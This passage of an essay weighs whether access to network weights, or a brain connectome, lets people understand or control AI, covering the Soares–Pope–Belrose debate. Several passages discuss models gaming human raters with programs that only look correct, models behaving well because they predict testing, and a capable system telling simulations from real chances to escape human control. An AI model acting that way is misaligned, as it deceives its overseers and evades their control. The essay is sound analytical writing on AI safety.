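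He is especially interested in the circuits that determine what the brain learns to want. Marblestone's Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* takes up Byrnes's idea that a mostly hardwired steering subsystem in the brain supplies goals and rewards to a learning subsystem that starts out largely untrained. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint, gives this idea some support by noting that neuron types are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brain stem, not in the cortex or cerebellum, where most neurons are. Evolution may well have built many specialised circuits into these deep structures. But the number of cell types doesn't show what the circuits do, or whether they steer learning.

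In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose mapping a mammalian connectome, partly to make AI more robust. The plan doesn't require the map to contain every synaptic strength. Marblestone told Patel that even a connectome labelled with the molecules at each synapse would not be the same as having the synaptic weights. He suggests also recording neural activity and training a model to predict that activity from the map.

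This claim is more modest than that of Jain and Lichtman (2026), who call the connectome "the foundational blueprint of brain function". The missing strengths and modulators are a serious problem for calculating brain activity from a connectome, but they matter less for questions about overall design. However, because a connectome captures a single moment, it can only narrow down the possible learning rules, which describe how synapses change.

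### What follows from the worm

Sceptics sometimes compare an AI system's weights to the worm's wiring diagram, which biologists have had for decades without being able to explain how the worm works. They conclude that having the weights won't explain the AI system either.

The weak point is the analogy. Biologists lacked most of the values in the neuron equation, so they might have failed even if nervous systems are easy to explain once all the data are in. Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the argument. Let "hard" mean that a complete record would still leave the worm very difficult to explain, and "easy" mean that it would not. Then

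$$\frac{P(\text{hard}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{hard})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{easy})}\times\frac{P(\text{hard})}{P(\text{easy})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that with so many values missing, attempts to explain the worm had a 95 per cent probability of failure if the worm is hard to explain and 90 per cent if it is easy. Failure would then multiply the odds that the worm is hard to explain by only 1.06. If researchers had all the values, and the probability of failure fell to 50 per cent for an easy worm but stayed at 95 per cent for a hard one, failure would multiply the odds by 1.9. Decades of work on the worm may therefore provide less evidence about AI than a few years of failed attempts to explain networks whose weights everyone can read.

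The wiring has explained some things about the worm. It guided the experiments on touch, and it helped Creamer and colleagues predict neural activity once they had fitted the missing connection strengths, so part of the difficulty in explaining the worm evidently came from missing data.

But their fitted model doesn't explain how a worm decides to turn round. Its thousands of numbers together predict activity fairly well, so its makers are in a similar position to someone who has a language model's weights. The sceptics are still right that a record can be good enough for prediction without giving anyone a short account of how the system works. The microprocessor study and the attempts to explain language models are better evidence for this than the worm, because no data were missing in those cases.

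A network's abilities may not always have a short explanation. People have long written instruction books for Go, and the books help, but they leave out much of what strong players know. If a language model's abilities are like this, researchers could correctly explain hundreds of its circuits and still be unable to predict most of what it does.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a more careful argument than the one from the worm, in response to a 2023 essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose arguing that AI is easy to control. Soares says that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what happens inside a model. He grants that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains and calls access to the weights a reason for hope. But he thinks interpretability research is slow, and he expects people to learn from it how to build more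 capable systems before they learn how to make those systems safe. For example, a researcher who can see that part of a network duplicates work could design a more efficient one without knowing what goals it would have.

This seems plausible, since finding waste in a network should take less understanding than predicting its behaviour in every situation. The work on sparse models gives a small reason for doubt, because making those networks easier to read made them less efficient. But those researchers were trying to explain networks, not improve them, so it is still very uncertain which kind of knowledge will come first.

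### From gradients to safety

Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the essay. Its point about access to the weights was that developers can use them to shape a model's behaviour even if they have no idea how it works inside.

Belrose, who led interpretability research at the group EleutherAI, had made the argument a few months earlier in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which calls brains black boxes and artificial networks white boxes. Parents and teachers can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments, which sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect. AI developers can read and change every weight, and they can use backpropagation to calculate which small change would most improve the model's performance "on any criterion we specify".

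These terms caused much of the disagreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a network a "black box" if nobody understands it, even if all its weights are available. Byrnes proposes dropping both terms and agreeing on two facts. The first is that it could take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana", whereas an aircraft's designers could soon explain why it tilts left at low air pressure. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can inspect all its weights and activity and improve it by gradient descent, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain.

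People can adjust a system without understanding it, as they could with a sealed box covered in knobs. So Soares can be right that people don't understand AI systems, and Pope can be right that developers can shape them anyway. This leaves open whether shaping them by gradients is enough to make them safe.

Gradient descent changes the weights $w$ in small steps to reduce an average error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i)\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

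Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training examples, $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's output for example $x_i$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The function $\ell$ measures how far each output is from what the developers want. Someone therefore has to specify the desired behaviour before there is a gradient to follow, because it can't be derived from the weights. If human raters score a model's computer programs and miss a subtle fault, a program that only looks correct gets the same score as one that is correct. Following an accurate gradient then improves the raters' scores, whether or not the programs are correct.

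The same difficulty affects Belrose's claim that someone with full access to a human brain could calculate the exact changes to its synapses that would produce a desired change in behaviour. The calculation would need either a list of examples that captures the desired behaviour or enough understanding to recognise that behaviour in the synapses. The list would leave out some situations, and people lack the understanding.

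Belrose also argues that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick". All of a model's internal activity goes into the calculation, so if the model were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would notice the plan and probably weaken it. A small example shows where this can fail. Suppose that a model should output the same number it receives, but it has one extra neuron:

$$f(x) = x + v\max(0,\,x-10)$$

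The weight $v$ is 1, and every training example is between 0 and 5. The extra neuron is silent on all of these examples, so the gradient for $v$ is exactly zero and training doesn't change it. On an input of 12, the model outputs 14. Training could adjust every weight, but it didn't correct this fault because the fault had no effect on any training example.

This shows that a hidden fault can survive, but not that one is likely to appear. Something would have to create the extra neuron, and many developers use a training method that slowly shrinks all weights, which would eventually reduce $v$ to nearly zero. A model that made secret plans during training would also be using neurons that could do something more useful. Belrose relies on this point when she argues that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that secret plotting doesn't improve a model's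 ratings from humans.

That may be right, but the argument now depends on which solutions training tends to find, and access to the weights doesn't settle that. A model's good behaviour could come from its goals or from a prediction that it will be tested, and its scores could be identical on every example either way. Researchers have to find out by experiment which kind of model training produces. If they find a fault, access to the weights lets them correct it more precisely than anyone can correct a brain. For example, adding the input 12 to the training examples gives $v$ a nonzero gradient, and gradient descent will then push $v$ towards zero.

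Belrose also finds encouragement in animals' innate reward systems, which directly change their neural circuits and, in humans, fairly reliably produce empathy for friends and care for children. She infers that similarly simple rewards could work for AI. Byrnes replies that knowing a simple solution exists doesn't help if nobody knows what it is. He guesses that the innate drives behind human compassion would take perhaps hundreds of lines of code to describe, and nobody has written them. Training on human ratings teaches a model what adults prefer, which is different from giving it those drives. If Marblestone's project succeeded, the brain's steering circuits might provide some of the missing information, so a connectome could help with AI safety in a way that a language model's weights can't.

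Byrnes objects more broadly that the argument may apply only to systems trained much like current language models. Pope and Belrose value experiments in which researchers reset a model, try a different intervention and compare the results. A system that kept learning would change even from reading the morning's news, so earlier test results might no longer apply. Belrose answered that researchers could let the system learn in various settings as part of the experiment. This would help, but they could never test everything it might learn later.

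He also points out that a method of control is useful only if people choose to use it safely. Developers can use gradients to optimize a system for any criterion, and some may want a system that pursues profit or military advantage as hard as it can.

Soares worries most that tests in simulation may not show how a very capable system would act when it matters most, because the system might be able to tell a simulation from a real chance to escape human control. Theories often fail when scientists first apply them to new conditions, as Newton's laws did at very high energies, and Soares doubts that people would get a second try. Belrose answers that progress will probably be gradual, with each system only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers could discover their mistakes while they could still correct them. She agrees that sudden jumps in capability would be dangerous and attributes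 almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to them. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will improve, which nobody can learn from a weights file or a connectome.
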